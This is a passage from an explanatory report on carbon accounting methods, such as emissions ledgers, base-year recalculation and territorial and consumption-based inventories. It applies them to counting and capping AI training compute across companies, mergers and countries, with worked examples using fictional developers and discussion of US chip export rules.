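In the car-door example, the power plant passes 1,000 tonnes to the factory. The factory adds its own 200 and passes 1,200 to the car maker. The car maker adds 50 and holds 1,250 until it sells the cars. If the factory sold only three quarters of its doors, it would pass on 900 tonnes and keep 300. The car maker would then hold 950, and the balances would still add up to 1,250.

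A company with several products has to divide its emissions among them. Kaplan and Ramanna apply activity-based costing, a cost accounting method that assigns shared costs according to what causes them. Suppose the factory makes 10,000 doors and 5,000 bonnets, and a bonnet takes twice as much energy as a door. Each door is then assigned 60 kilograms of CO2e and each bonnet 120. An equal split would assign 80 kilograms to every item, so door buyers would take on some of the bonnets' emissions.

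Kaplan and Ramanna (2026) point out in *E-ledgers Carbon Accounting* that a financial auditor would usually accept the equal split, because the company's total is still correct. Their system needs more accuracy because each customer records the figure for the particular product it buys. An auditor would check the direct emissions, their division among products and the transfer to the customer. At each sale, the supplier subtracts an amount from its ledger and the customer adds the same amount, so the auditor can compare the two entries.

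### Objections, replies and uptake

Most objections concern downstream emissions. Burning the fuel that an oil company sells typically causes about 90% of the company's total emissions, according to the World Resources Institute, but E-ledgers would leave those emissions out of the company's account. The institute worries that producers would pass responsibility for these emissions to their customers and stop looking for ways to reduce them. The journal article *A commentary on E-liability* (2024) similarly concludes that much of the method isn't new and that the new parts lose useful information.

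Kaplan and Ramanna replied that including downstream emissions would count them twice, that companies struggle to get data from customers, and that they have more influence over suppliers. As a partial remedy, they later proposed that companies disclose the emissions performance of some consumer products that use energy. The institute also asked who would keep a ledger for a private motorist, and what would happen to the balance when the motorist died. The 2026 paper assigns end consumers' emissions to ledgers for their jurisdictions, which means the emissions are counted but the oil company has little reason to reduce them.

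The practical objection is that every company depends on its suppliers' figures. A car factory can have 10,000 to 15,000 suppliers, according to Kaplan (2024), and one critic quoted by Trellis, a news site on sustainable business, called the system "brittle". In one case study of a tyre company, the accounts covered only four of 200 raw materials, and those figures were estimates. Kaplan and Ramanna answer that a few companies can start with estimates and replace them as more suppliers join, but they accept that the system will probably need regulation in the long run. The tyre study suggests that the system would need regulation fairly early, since a supplier with high emissions has little reason to volunteer.

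The E-liability Institute (2023), which promotes the method, reported more than 50 pilot projects under way by December 2023. The business coalition Carbon Measures has since adopted the ledger approach. Some critics suspect the new groups of serving the petrochemical industry, a charge that *The False Conflict Holding Back Emissions Accounting* dismisses as a caricature. Neither the pilots nor the coalition makes the system compulsory. Kaplan and Ramanna now describe it as a complement to existing disclosures. That seems right, because overlapping accounts help a company look for ways to cut emissions across its value chain but don't help a regulator that wants a total.

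### One teacher, many students

Letting developers transfer compute to their customers would undermine a cap. A developer that sells access to a model still has the model, unlike the factory, which gives up each door it sells. If the developer could transfer the training compute to its customers, its balance would fall while its model stayed just as capable. Under a limit of 3 × 10^26 FLOP a year, Alder could eliminate its 15% excess by transferring about 13% of its compute. A seller should therefore tell buyers how much compute went into a model, but should not subtract that compute from its own account.

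Regulators might still want to divide a teacher's compute among its students. Bashir, Grimaldi and colleagues, in *Amortizing AI Training Carbon Footprint*, examine the same problem for the emissions from training a model. The simplest method divides the training total by the number of requests the model will serve in its lifetime. Applied to compute and weighted by use, it gives:

student's share = teacher's training compute × student's use of the teacher ÷ teacher's lifetime use

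In the example, running the teacher for the student took 4 × 10^24 FLOP. If the teacher performs 10^27 FLOP for all its users before it is retired, the student is assigned 0.4% of the teacher's training compute, or 8 × 10^23 FLOP, which brings the student's total to 1.38 × 10^25. If the developer retires the teacher after only 10^26 FLOP, the share rises to 4% and the total to 2.1 × 10^25. Nobody will know the teacher's lifetime use when the student is trained, so the regulator would have to use a forecast or revise the figure later.

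Other methods also have problems. A regulator could allocate the compute in proportion to revenue, but companies are unlikely to disclose their revenue. Nobody can observe how much people use a model that anyone can download. Bashir and colleagues note that the emissions from training Meta's Llama 3 would be counted thousands of times if every company using it reported them in full, and left out entirely if none did. They list three possible conventions, none of which has become standard: only the original developer reports the training emissions, the developer publishes a share for each download or request, or each user declares a share and explains it.

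For a limit on capability, dividing a teacher's compute among its students is a mistake in any case, because a second student doesn't make the first less capable. Each student's record should include the teacher's compute in full, but only the company that trained the teacher should count it towards a yearly cap. A buyer may not know how much compute went into a commercial teacher. Casper and colleagues would accept a reasonable estimate, for example from the market price of compute, and they suggest a separate threshold for cost, because a buyer at least knows what it paid.

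Such records require knowing which model each one was derived from. Raza, Zarubiieva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose that developers voluntarily publish the base model, hardware and training time of every model derived from an open one. Their inputs don't support their estimate that models derived from Llama 3 have together used between half and three times as much compute as the original. They list 146 derived models at up to 500 chip-hours each, or at most 73,000 hours, about 1% of the original's 7.7 million. Reaching half would take about 7,700 derived models at 500 hours each. This gap is a good argument for the records they propose, since nobody can currently check how many derived models exist.

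Suppose Birch had trained a teacher with 2 × 10^26 FLOP the year before, and Alder used it to train a model at all three sites. Alder's yearly account would show 3.456 × 10^26 FLOP, and Birch's account for the previous year would show 2 × 10^26. The record for Alder's model would show 5.456 × 10^26, because it includes the teacher's FLOP. An official who added the records for the two models would get 7.456 × 10^26, which is 2 × 10^26 more than the chips performed.

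## Adjusting past figures after mergers, acquisitions and sales

Most climate targets compare a company's current emissions with those of a past year, called the base year. The comparison is fair only if both figures cover the same operations, but companies often buy and sell plants between the two years.

### Why selling a plant is not a cut

WBCSD gives the example of Beta, a fictional company with three business units. In the base year each unit emits 25 tonnes of CO2, so Beta's total is 75. Output then grows, and each unit emits 30 tonnes. At the start of the third year, Beta sells one unit and reports 60 tonnes for the other two. All three units emit more than in the base year, but Beta's reported total is 15 tonnes lower because the sold unit's emissions have moved to the buyer's account.

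To remove the false cut, Beta recalculates its base year as if it had never owned the unit:

recalculated base = original base + base-year emissions of operations bought − base-year emissions of operations sold

Beta's base falls from 75 tonnes to 50, so its 60 tonnes are now a rise of 10. The buyer adds 25 tonnes to its own base. If the unit still emits 30 tonnes, the buyer reports a rise of 5 tonnes instead of 30. When Endesa, a Spanish power company, sold its stake in a business with six power plants to the Italian company ENEL in 2002, it removed the plants' emissions from its base year.

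Recalculation also removes real cuts from a company's record. If Beta had reduced the third unit's emissions from 25 tonnes to 15 before selling it, Beta's recalculated figures would not show the reduction. A member of the group revising the protocol's corporate standard raised this problem in August 2026. The protocol's staff replied that the purpose of recalculation is to make changes in the figures match changes in emissions, and that companies could describe investments in such cuts outside the inventory. Another member pointed out that under international financial reporting guidance, companies are not supposed to restate earlier figures after this kind of deal.

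### Which changes count

The 2004 standard requires companies to recalculate past figures that are significantly affected by a transfer of operations between companies, some outsourcing, a change of method or data, or the discovery of an error. Ordinary growth or decline does not require recalculation.

| Event | Recalculate the base year? |
|---|---|
| The company buys or sells a plant that existed in the base year | Yes |
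| It hands its deliveries to a contractor and stops reporting them | Yes |
| It gets a more accurate emission factor for the same fuel | Yes |
| It discovers that it left out a boiler | Yes |
| It opens a plant, closes one or raises output | No |
| It switches from coal to gas | No |
| It buys a plant that opened after the base year | No |

The first four events change the company's figures without changing the amount of gas that reaches the atmosphere. A new conversion factor has the same effect. For example, a landfill's total is a third higher with the 2013 value for methane than with the 1996 value.

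The last row is less obvious. Emissions really rose when the plant opened, and the buyer takes over that rise along with the plant. In another of WBCSD's examples, a company with a base of 50 tonnes now emits 60 and then buys a newly built plant that emits 20. Its base stays at 50, so its account shows an increase of 30 tonnes.

Under the 2004 rules, outsourcing doesn't trigger a recalculation if the company still reports the emissions in Scope 2 or 3. The total doesn't change, but a company with a separate Scope 1 target could meet it by hiring contractors. The new draft would therefore also move the emissions between scopes in the base year. In a live poll in August, 19 of 36 members wanted to require this and 11 wanted to recommend it, according to GHG Protocol. Old records may not show the outsourced activity separately, which would make the adjustment difficult.

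### Buying a company halfway through a year

The protocol's guidance on timing gives an example with two companies. Company A emits 10 tonnes every year, while company B emits 1, 2, 3 and 3 tonnes in years 1 to 4. Year 1 is the base year, and A buys B halfway through year 3.

Under the all-year option, A includes all of B's emissions in both year 3 and the base year. Under the pro-rata option, A includes half of B's emissions in both years, then switches to full figures in year 4. A company with a rolling base year applies either option to the previous year instead of year 1.

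| Base year | Option | Year 3 (tonnes) | Change | Year 4 (tonnes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | All-year | 13 against 11 | +2 | 13 against 11 | +2 |
| Fixed | Pro-rata | 11.5 against 10.5 | +1 | 13 against 11 | +2 |
| Rolling | All-year | 13 against 12 | +1 | 13 against 13 | 0 |
| Rolling | Pro-rata | 11.5 against 11 | +0.5 | 13 against 13 | 0 |

Without recalculation, A would compare 13 tonnes with 10 in year 4 and report a rise of 3. One of those tonnes is B's base-year emissions, which only changed owner. Recalculating a fixed base year removes that tonne and keeps the 2 tonnes by which B grew. With a rolling base year, the yearly changes add up to 1 tonne at most, because B's growth before year 2 never enters A's account. A company using a rolling base year could therefore keep buying fast-growing businesses and never report most of their growth.

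A rolling base year needs less old data and lets a company keep the credit for cuts it made at a plant before selling it, but few companies appear to use one. In GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Meeting Minutes, Subgroup 1, Meeting #7* (2025), 10 of 14 members voted to drop the option, and one argued that comparing only with the previous year makes reports less transparent. The draft still lets a company move its base year forward when it sets a new target. Doing this often would have much the same effect as a rolling base year, so members want companies to disclose and explain each move.

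Members disagreed more about when to recalculate. In March 2026, 7 of 13 opposed recommending that companies recalculate in the year of the deal, as GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Meeting Minutes, Subgroup 1, Meeting #12* (2026) record. Large companies make deals every year, and the buyer rarely has a full year's data from the business it just bought. The August draft keeps the recommendation but adds an exception for when recalculating that year isn't feasible. The all-year option is preferred, but companies may also use pro-rata figures or wait until the following year. With this exception, 30 of 31 members supported the recommendation, four of them with minor edits.

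### The 5% threshold

Recalculating after every small deal would take too much work, so companies set a significance threshold and ignore changes below it. The 2004 standard lets them choose the threshold. The draft in GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Technical Working Group, Full TWG Meeting #8* (2026) recommends at most 5% of base-year emissions, applied to each scope, though a company could still choose a higher figure. In the August poll, 24 of 35 members supported the 5% figure, 6 opposed it and 5 abstained. The scope 3 threshold had been more contentious in June, when 10 of 16 subgroup members chose 5% and 4 chose 10%, according to GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Meeting Minutes, Subgroup 1, Meeting #14* (2026).

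Opponents objected that 5% of one company's emissions can exceed another company's entire inventory, and that an error below 5% can still determine whether a company has met its target. The second objection seems stronger. If a company with a base of 100,000 tonnes has promised a 10% cut, it could sell plants that emitted 4,900 tonnes in the base year, leave its base unchanged and be almost halfway to its target.

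The draft doesn't specify how to treat a purchase and a sale that offset each other. Suppose a company with base-year emissions of 100,000 tonnes buys a plant that emitted 6,000 tonnes that year and sells another that emitted the same amount. Netting the two deals leaves the total correct, though any breakdown by site would be out of date. If the sold plant had emitted only 2,000 tonnes, the net change would be 4%, which is below the threshold, so the base would go unadjusted and be 4,000 tonnes too low. The protocol's staff said the subgroup hadn't considered netting and suggested that any single event above the threshold could trigger a recalculation.

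A bigger gap concerns small changes that add up over several years. A company that sells 2% of its base-year operations every year never crosses a 5% threshold if it judges each year separately, but after five years it has sold 10%. The draft covers "several cumulative changes", and staff acknowledged that the text may need to be clearer about changes in different years. California's former emissions registry explicitly counted all changes since the base year toward a 10% threshold.

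### When old data are missing

When a larger company buys a small business that kept no emissions records, the draft first recommends estimating the missing figures, preferably by measuring a recent year's emissions and scaling them back to the base year. For example, if a cement works now emits 60,000 tonnes a year and made 20% less cement in the base year, the estimate is 48,000 tonnes. This assumes that making a tonne of cement caused the same emissions then as now, so it misses any improvement in emissions per tonne since the base year.

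If no reasonable estimate is possible and the gap would make the comparison unreliable, the company may choose a later base year. If the individual change is insignificant, the company may simply disclose that it hasn't recalculated. All 32 members who voted on this order of options supported it, 10 of them with minor edits. The last option was the most controversial, and it makes the problem of small changes worse because each deal in a long series could count as insignificant.

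### Alder buys Cedar

Suppose a law limits each developer's yearly training compute to 80% of what it used in a base year. Alder used 2 × 10^26 FLOP in that year. It now buys Cedar, a smaller developer. Both are training at exactly 80% of their base-year compute, so Alder is using less training compute this year than in the year of its three-site run.

| | Base (FLOP) | Cap (FLOP) | Compute used (FLOP) |
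|---|---|---|---|
| Alder before the purchase | 2 × 10^26 | 1.6 × 10^26 | 1.6 × 10^26 |
| Cedar before the purchase | 5 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 |
| Together, without recalculation | 2 × 10^26 | 1.6 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 |
| Together, with recalculation | 2.5 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 |

Without recalculation, Alder exceeds its cap by 25%, although neither business has used any more training compute than before. Recalculation raises the cap to match Alder's total exactly. The authority must also cancel Cedar's old cap. If Cedar survived as a subsidiary with its own cap of 4 × 10^25 FLOP, the group could claim 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP, a fifth more than the two companies' combined cap when they were separate.

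If a cap is based on past use, base-year compute should move with the business, and the authority should subtract from one company's record exactly what it adds to the other's. A percentage threshold would break this rule. Suppose Alder sold a research unit with a base of 8 × 10^24 FLOP to a developer whose own base was 2 × 10^25. The unit is 4% of Alder's base, too little to change Alder's cap, but it is 40% of the buyer's, so the buyer's cap would rise by 6.4 × 10^24. The two companies could then lawfully train more in total than before the sale. Five such sales would also remove 20% of Alder's base-year operations, which is the entire cut the law requires. A compute ledger should therefore have no threshold for transfers. There are far fewer AI developers than companies that emit greenhouse gases, so the extra work should be manageable.

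The authority also needs to decide what counts as a business. A power plant's emissions transfer with the plant when it is sold, but a developer can sell its chips and rent others the next day. If operations belong to whoever directs the jobs, Alder could sell Site 1 to Birch and rent it back without changing either company's base-year compute. Base-year compute should transfer to another company only when a training programme does, along with its staff, models and projects. A company that buys only chips would have to fit their use under its existing cap.

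A developer founded after the base year has a base of zero and so would have a cap of zero. This matters more for AI than for cement because so much of the AI industry is new. A workable law would have to give new developers a starting allowance, and a company that buys one should take over that allowance in place of a base.

Companies would also have a reason to overstate their base, because a higher base raises their cap. Suppose a developer has lost its base-year logs and estimates that year's compute from this year's 4 × 10^25 FLOP, assuming that compute is proportional to electricity use. Its electricity use hasn't changed, so it estimates a base of 4 × 10^25. If its old chips performed half as many operations per kilowatt-hour, its true base was 2 × 10^25, and the estimate would double its cap. A developer should therefore use a low estimate for a missing base year, whereas an EU operator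 must use a high one for gaps in its current emissions. When the authority corrects an error or changes how it counts operations, it should recalculate the base and the cap together.

For deals in the middle of a year, the all-year option is safer. Suppose Cedar had used its full annual allowance of 4 × 10^25 FLOP by the end of June, when Alder bought it, and then used another 2 × 10^25 for training in the second half. Under the pro-rata option, Alder would report 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP, equal to its cap, and Cedar's excess from the first half would stay in the account of a company that may no longer exist. Under the all-year option, Alder would report 2.2 × 10^26 against a cap of 2 × 10^26 and would be responsible for the excess. Alder can protect itself by checking Cedar's logs before it signs, and the authority could refuse to transfer the base until it receives the logs.

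### Fixed caps and caps on single runs

A fixed cap gives every developer the same limit, so there is no base year to recalculate. Under the limit of 3 × 10^26 FLOP a year used earlier for Alder and Birch, two separate developers may use 6 × 10^26 between them, but only 3 × 10^26 if they merge. Splitting a company has the opposite effect. Alder's three-site run was 15% over the limit, but if two successor companies each did half of it, both would be well under.

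How to treat mergers and splits depends on the cap's purpose. If the cap is meant to stop any one developer from becoming too powerful, a merged company should get one cap, and the room lost in the merger is not a problem. When a company splits, the rules for affiliates and partners would keep the resulting companies under a shared cap until they were really independent. If the cap is meant to limit total compute, a fixed cap per developer works poorly even with these rules, because every new developer raises the total allowed by another 3 × 10^26.

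Mergers and splits should not change how much compute a cap on each run allows, such as the draft treaty's 10^24 FLOP, because compute is counted by model, whoever owns it. If Cedar had used 6 × 10^23 FLOP on a half-trained model before the purchase, Alder could use at most 4 × 10^23 more on it afterwards.

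## Assigning totals to countries: the territorial rule and its rivals

Countries count emissions by where they occur, so selling a plant to another company doesn't change a country's total. This rule works less well when a country's companies own power stations abroad, when its people buy goods made elsewhere, or when its AI developers train models on chips located abroad.

### How a national inventory is built

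*Reporting Guidance and Tables* (Sanz Sánchez, Bhattacharya and Mareckova, 2006), a chapter of the IPCC's guidelines, sets out the basic rule. A national inventory includes the greenhouse gases that human activity releases or removes within the country's territory and in offshore areas under its jurisdiction. Compilers sort them into five sectors: energy, industrial processes and product use, farming and land use, waste, and a small "other" group. They estimate each subcategory separately and add up the results.

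The IPCC's basic method multiplies activity data by an emission factor:

emissions = activity data × emission factor

Activity data record how much of something people did, such as litres of petrol sold or tonnes of cement made. For horse manure, the activity data are the number of horses, and the standard factor for a country like Croatia is 1.1 kilograms of methane per horse a year. A country with 10,000 horses therefore reports 11 tonnes of methane, or 308 tonnes of CO2e at a GWP of 28, without having to measure emissions at any stable.

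The guidelines depart from the territorial rule where another rule gives better data. A country counts the CO2 from all road fuel sold there, even if drivers burn it across the border. Goodwin, Gillenwater and colleagues (2019) explain in *Introduction to National GHG Inventories* that sales statistics are widely available and usually much more accurate than records of where people drive. Luxembourg, where fuel has long been cheap, therefore counts the emissions of many foreign motorists. If CO2 leaks from an underground store that crosses a border, the country where the operator injected it counts the leak. National totals exclude emissions from fuel used for international shipping and aviation.

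Compilers must not leave a cell in the tables blank. Where they have no figure, they enter one code if the source doesn't exist in the country and another if it exists but nobody has estimated it. A third code marks confidential figures, which a country can merge into a larger category so that they still count towards the total. A compute ledger could treat military data centres the same way, since governments are very unlikely to agree to publish figures for each site.

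### From a base year to an assigned amount

Under the Kyoto Protocol, each country with a target received an assigned amount, its limit for the five years from 2008 to 2012 before any trading:

assigned amount = base-year emissions × target percentage × 5

Croatia's target was 95% of its 1990 emissions. UNFCCC reviewers accepted a base-year figure of 31,321,790 tonnes of CO2e, which gives:

31,321,790 × 0.95 × 5 = 148,778,503 tonnes

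Small corrections to the base year mattered because the formula multiplies them by 4.75. Croatia first reported 32,527,325 tonnes for 1990. After expert reviewers questioned parts of the inventory, it lowered the figure by 1.2 million tonnes, which cut its assigned amount by 5.7 million. But adding methane from industrial wastewater, which Croatia had left out, doubled the base-year figure for wastewater. An assigned amount stayed fixed for the whole period once the UN climate secretariat had recorded it, whereas a company's base year can change.

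### Croatia's power plants in other republics

Croatia wanted to add another 3.5 million tonnes to its base year for power plants outside its borders. It had belonged to Yugoslavia until 1991, and Yugoslav planners built coal plants near the mines, which were all in other republics. Croatia explained in its appeal (UNFCCC, *Appeal by Croatia against a final decision of the enforcement branch*, 2010) that it had therefore invested in plants in those republics. In 1990, fossil-fuelled plants on its own territory supplied only 27% of the electricity it used. After independence, the plants it had invested in were in foreign countries, so its base year did not include their emissions.

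The members of the UN climate convention accepted this argument in 2006 and let Croatia add the 3.5 million tonnes. They also said the decision did not affect the past emissions of Bosnia and Herzegovina, Serbia or Montenegro, so the same tonnes could appear in both Croatia's base year and another country's inventory. None of those three countries had a Kyoto target, so no other country's limit would have fallen to compensate. With the addition, Croatia's assigned amount came to 165,403,503 tonnes, 16.6 million more than without it.

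The reviewers rejected the addition, and in November 2009 the protocol's enforcement branch, a panel that ruled on breaches, agreed with them. The branch held that the 2006 decision concerned commitments under the convention and did not apply to the protocol, a separate treaty with its own decision-making body. The protocol let former communist countries choose a base year other than 1990, but it did not let them add tonnes to the 1990 figure. The branch suspended Croatia from emissions trading.

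Croatia objected that decisions under the convention had allowed Bulgaria, Hungary, Poland, Romania and Slovenia to use other base years, and had given Iceland special treatment for single large projects. The comparison with the first five is weak, because they still used emissions from their own territory. Iceland's case was closer, because its concession also went beyond choosing another year. The branch replied that it had no mandate to judge whether countries had received equal treatment.

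Croatia had forecast that without the addition it would exceed its limit by 21 to 25 million tonnes. It withdrew its appeal in August 2011 and accepted the lower figure that December. The branch restored its trading rights in February 2012, according to UNFCCC's *Decision under paragraph 2 of section X* (2012). By then the forecast looked far too high. After several years of recession, Croatia's 2012 emissions were 17.3% below the base year, according to UNFCCC reviewers.

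The branch ruled only that the exception came from the wrong body, and did not decide whether Croatia deserved the tonnes. The underlying problem could easily recur under national compute caps based on past use. Suppose Alder's three-site run took place in the base year, so that X's base includes only the 1.728 × 10^26 FLOP from Site 1. If Birch then ended the lease on Site 2 and Alder replaced it with 25,000 chips in X, X's total would rise by half, to 2.592 × 10^26, although Alder was training no more than before. A treaty could let Y transfer part of its cap to X, as long as Y's cap fell by as much as X's rose, but it would have to include that rule from the start.

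### Counting by consumption

Croatia's complaint was partly that it had used the electricity. Consumption-based accounting would assign the emissions to Croatia for that reason, since it counts emissions where people use the goods:

consumption emissions = territorial emissions − emissions from making exports + emissions from making imports

If a country emits 100 million tonnes, including 25 million from making exports, and producing its imports emits 5 million tonnes abroad, its consumption total is 80 million tonnes.

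The difficult part is tracing imports through supply chains. A car from Germany may contain Chinese steel made with Australian coal. Economists use tables of what each industry in each country buys from every other industry, and calculate:

E = f (I − A)⁻¹ y

Here y is what a country's households, government and investors buy, A lists the inputs each industry needs per dollar of output, f is each industry's direct emissions per dollar of output, and I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. The inverse adds up the purchases, the inputs needed to make them, the inputs needed to make those inputs, and so on. If a single industry uses 20 cents of its own output for every dollar it produces, buying $100 of its goods requires 100 ÷ (1 − 0.2) = $125 of production. If the industry emits half a kilogram of CO2 per dollar of output, the buyer's country counts 62.5 kilograms.

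In 2010, Steven Davis and Ken Caldeira published the results of applying this method to world trade from 2004. A net 22.5% of the CO2 emitted in China came from making goods for consumers elsewhere, so China's consumption total was 77.5 tonnes for every 100 emitted on its territory. For the United States, net imports made up 10.8% of the consumption total, which was therefore about 112 tonnes for every 100 emitted at home. In several rich European countries, including Britain and Switzerland, imports accounted for more than 30% of consumption emissions. China's gap has since narrowed, and later estimates put its net exports closer to a tenth of its emissions.

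Supporters of the consumption rule argue that a rich country shouldn't get credit for closing its steelworks and importing steel instead. They also think it unfair to hold an exporter alone responsible for goods that other people wanted. The consumption and territorial rules both count each tonne once, so they give the same world total if the data are complete.

Defenders of the territorial rule reply that a government can regulate a factory on its own land but not one abroad, and that exporting countries gain wages and profits from the work. Under pure consumption accounting, when a country cleans up its export factories, the credit for the lower emissions goes to the countries that buy the goods. In 2015, Astrid Kander and colleagues proposed correcting this by subtracting a country's exports at the world average emissions for that industry. If the average is two tonnes of CO2 per tonne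 of steel and a country's exporters emit one, the country subtracts two for each tonne it exports and keeps a credit of one.

The calculation also depends on trade and production data from every trading partner, and errors in any of these data affect the result. Britain regularly publishes consumption figures but bases its legal carbon budgets on territorial emissions. This seems sensible, since consumption figures can help detect that a country has moved its pollution abroad but aren't precise enough to decide whether it has broken the law.

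### Three possible homes for compute

A treaty could assign training compute to the country where the chips stand, where the developer is based or where the hardware's owner is based. If each site's owners also own its chips, Alder's 100 days of training give these national totals in FLOP:

| Rule | Country X | Country Y | Country Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the chips | 1.728 × 10^26 | 8.64 × 10^25 | 8.64 × 10^25 |
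| Developer's base | 3.456 × 10^26 | 0 | 0 |
| Owners' base, by equity share | 2.07 × 10^26 | 1.38 × 10^26 | 0 |

Under a national cap of 2 × 10^26 FLOP a year, all three countries comply if the treaty counts compute by location. X exceeds the cap by 73% if the treaty counts by the developer's base and by almost 4% if it counts by ownership. Z hosts a quarter of the compute but has a total of zero under the last two rules.

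As with companies, the totals are right only if every country uses the same rule. If X counted by location, Y by ownership and Z by the developer's base, their reports would total 3.11 × 10^26 FLOP, leaving out a tenth of the compute. If X counted by the developer's base while Y and Z counted by location, the total would be 50% too high.

Of the three rules, assigning operations to the country where the developer is based is the closest to consumption accounting, because it treats Alder as the customer for Birch's computing. A treaty could go further and assign the operations to the countries whose people use the finished model. But nobody knows during training who those people will be, so the figure would come too late to limit the training.

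### The AI Diffusion rule

The United States has already tried to combine limits for countries with limits for companies. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion rule, which covered exports of advanced AI chips worldwide. The bureau measured the chips by total processing performance (TPP).

Most countries were to receive the same allotment of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, according to *The Parting Blow*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. Officials would normally approve licences up to that amount and refuse them beyond it. Alder's chips have a TPP of 16,000 each, so the allotment would cover about 49,000 of them, slightly fewer than Site 1 has. A small group of close allies had no such limit, while officials would normally refuse exports to China and other countries under a US arms embargo.

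Approval depended on the recipient's headquarters as well as the destination. A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in an allied country could expect approval even for a data centre elsewhere, while a Chinese company could expect refusal. Companies from allied countries could also apply for a general authorisation to build data centres abroad. Those that received it had to keep at least 75% of their AI computing power in allied countries and could place no more than 7% in any single country outside that group. American companies among them had to keep at least half in the United States.

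Chips that went to authorised companies did not count against the host country's allotment, as BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains. If Birch had bought the 25,000 chips at Site 3 under an ordinary licence, they would have used 400 million TPP, about half of Z's allotment. With an authorisation, Birch could have installed the same chips there without using any of the allotment. The country figures therefore did not measure how much computing power a country hosted.

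BIS recognised that one company may own a data centre, another may own the chips and a third may have the right to use them. It expected the chips' owner to apply and said it might ask the others for written assurances. This approach was never tested, because the Trump administration announced in May 2025, days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally rescinded most of the rule in November 2026.

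### Remote access since November 2026

The regulation that rescinded the old rule also closed a gap in the export controls, which had restricted Chinese companies' purchases of the most advanced American chips but let them rent time on those chips in other countries. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports on Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore suspected of selling such access. BIS (2026) described the new regulation as bringing controls on remote access into line with those on physical shipments.

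The BIS interim final rule on remote access to GPUs took effect on 19 November 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a seller needs a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that they will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to customers from China, Macau or another embargoed country. A customer counts as being from a country if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters there. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

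The threshold equals 750 of Alder's chips. If Alder were a Chinese company, the 25,000 chips at Site 2 would be about 33 times the threshold, whichever country they were in. Officials add up data centres that share work over a network, so Birch couldn't avoid the threshold by dividing the chips between two linked buildings. But a customer that rented 700 chips from each of two unconnected providers would apparently stay below the threshold, since it applies to the data centres and not to the customer's total.

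Location still matters for some exports. The regulation adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk that buyers there will pass chips on. It exempts qualifying American companies if the exporter reports the sale. The regulation is interim and open for comment until January 2027.

A headquarters test can assign a foreign subsidiary to its parent's country, but it is weaker when the whole company moves. Manus, an AI company founded in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. If a treaty counted compute by the developer's headquarters, a move like this would shift all of the developer's compute to another country's total, even if no chips moved.

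### Which country can check a run, and which can stop it

Location is the easiest rule for a treaty to verify. Inspectors in Z can count the 25,000 chips at Site 3 and calculate that they could perform at most 2.16 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. They don't need to know who the customer is or who owns the building. To check X's total under the developer's-base rule, inspectors would need Birch's customer records from Y and Z, and Alder could still conceal its role by using a shell company in a fourth country. Ownership is documented, but shares can change owners during a run.

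The advantage depends on finding the chips, which is harder than finding their owners. A treaty would therefore need a location register like the one Scher and colleagues propose, with inspections to check it. Purchase records would help, because an owner that had bought 100,000 chips and registered only 75,000 would need to explain the difference.

The power to stop a run is more divided. Only X's government can order Alder's managers to halt training everywhere, but if they refuse, it can cut the power only at Site 1. Y and Z can each shut down a quarter of the compute by force, but Alder might carry on with the rest. Y can also order Birch to end Alder's lease on Site 2. Under its export rules, the United States can restrict the use of American chips in countries where it has no police or inspectors.

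For national totals, a treaty should count operations in the country where they are performed. Enforcing a limit on single runs also requires the developer's home country to act, because no host country can see the whole of a run that crosses borders. If Alder split a run of 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP equally between the three countries, each would record 4 × 10^23, well under the draft treaty's limit of 10^24. X should therefore use reports from the host countries to keep a list of its developers' runs worldwide, and it should be required to stop any run that exceeds the limit. It should not add the foreign operations on that list to its own national total.

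Counting by location also works better if some countries refuse to join the treaty. If X stayed out, Y and Z would still have to account for half of Alder's compute and could shut that half down. Under the developer's-base rule, all of Alder's compute would be assigned to X, which would have no obligations under the treaty.

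## Activity without a home country: aviation and shipping fuels

A rule that counts emissions in the country where they occur doesn't work for international shipping and aviation, because ships and aircraft burn much of their fuel outside any country's territory. Governments have never agreed on who should count it. Each country reports the fuel it sells for international journeys, known as bunker fuel, as a memo item separate from its national total. *International Bunker Fuels and Multilateral Operations*, a GHG Management Institute training course, teaches inventory reviewers to check that a country has kept this fuel out of the total. Domestic flights and voyages count towards the total.

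The Kyoto Protocol kept this arrangement. Its national targets left out bunker fuels, and Article 2.2 required industrialised countries to limit these emissions through two UN agencies, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the International Maritime Organization (IMO). The article set no figure or deadline. The EU had wanted it to mention a tax on aviation fuel, but the final compromise left that out. In a separate decision, the parties asked the climate convention's scientific advisory body to keep working on how national inventories could include the emissions.

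The emissions have grown a great deal since then. International flights released roughly 260 million tonnes of CO2 in 1990 and about 600 million in 2019, and passenger traffic passed its 2019 level in 2024. Shipping accounts for around 3% of global greenhouse gas emissions (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). An IMO study put international shipping's CO2 emissions in 2018 at 740 million tonnes when it classed ships as international by their voyages, and at 919 million when it classed them by type and size. Even on the lower figure, international ships and aircraft together emit more CO2 than Japan.

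### Eight ways to assign a voyage

UNFCCC (1996), a note for negotiators, set out eight options for assigning these emissions. Suppose a Greek company owns a ship registered in Panama, and a firm in Cyprus operates it. The ship takes on fuel in Rotterdam and sails to Singapore, carrying German machines for a factory in Indonesia. It burns 1,000 tonnes of fuel, which releases about 3,150 tonnes of CO2.

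| Option | Who counts the 3,150 tonnes | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No allocation | Nobody | No government is responsible |
| 2. In proportion to national emissions | Every country | A landlocked country pays for shipping it may hardly use |
| 3. Sale of the fuel | The Netherlands | Ships can buy fuel elsewhere |
| 4. Nationality of the carrier | Greece, Panama or Cyprus | Flags and owners change easily |
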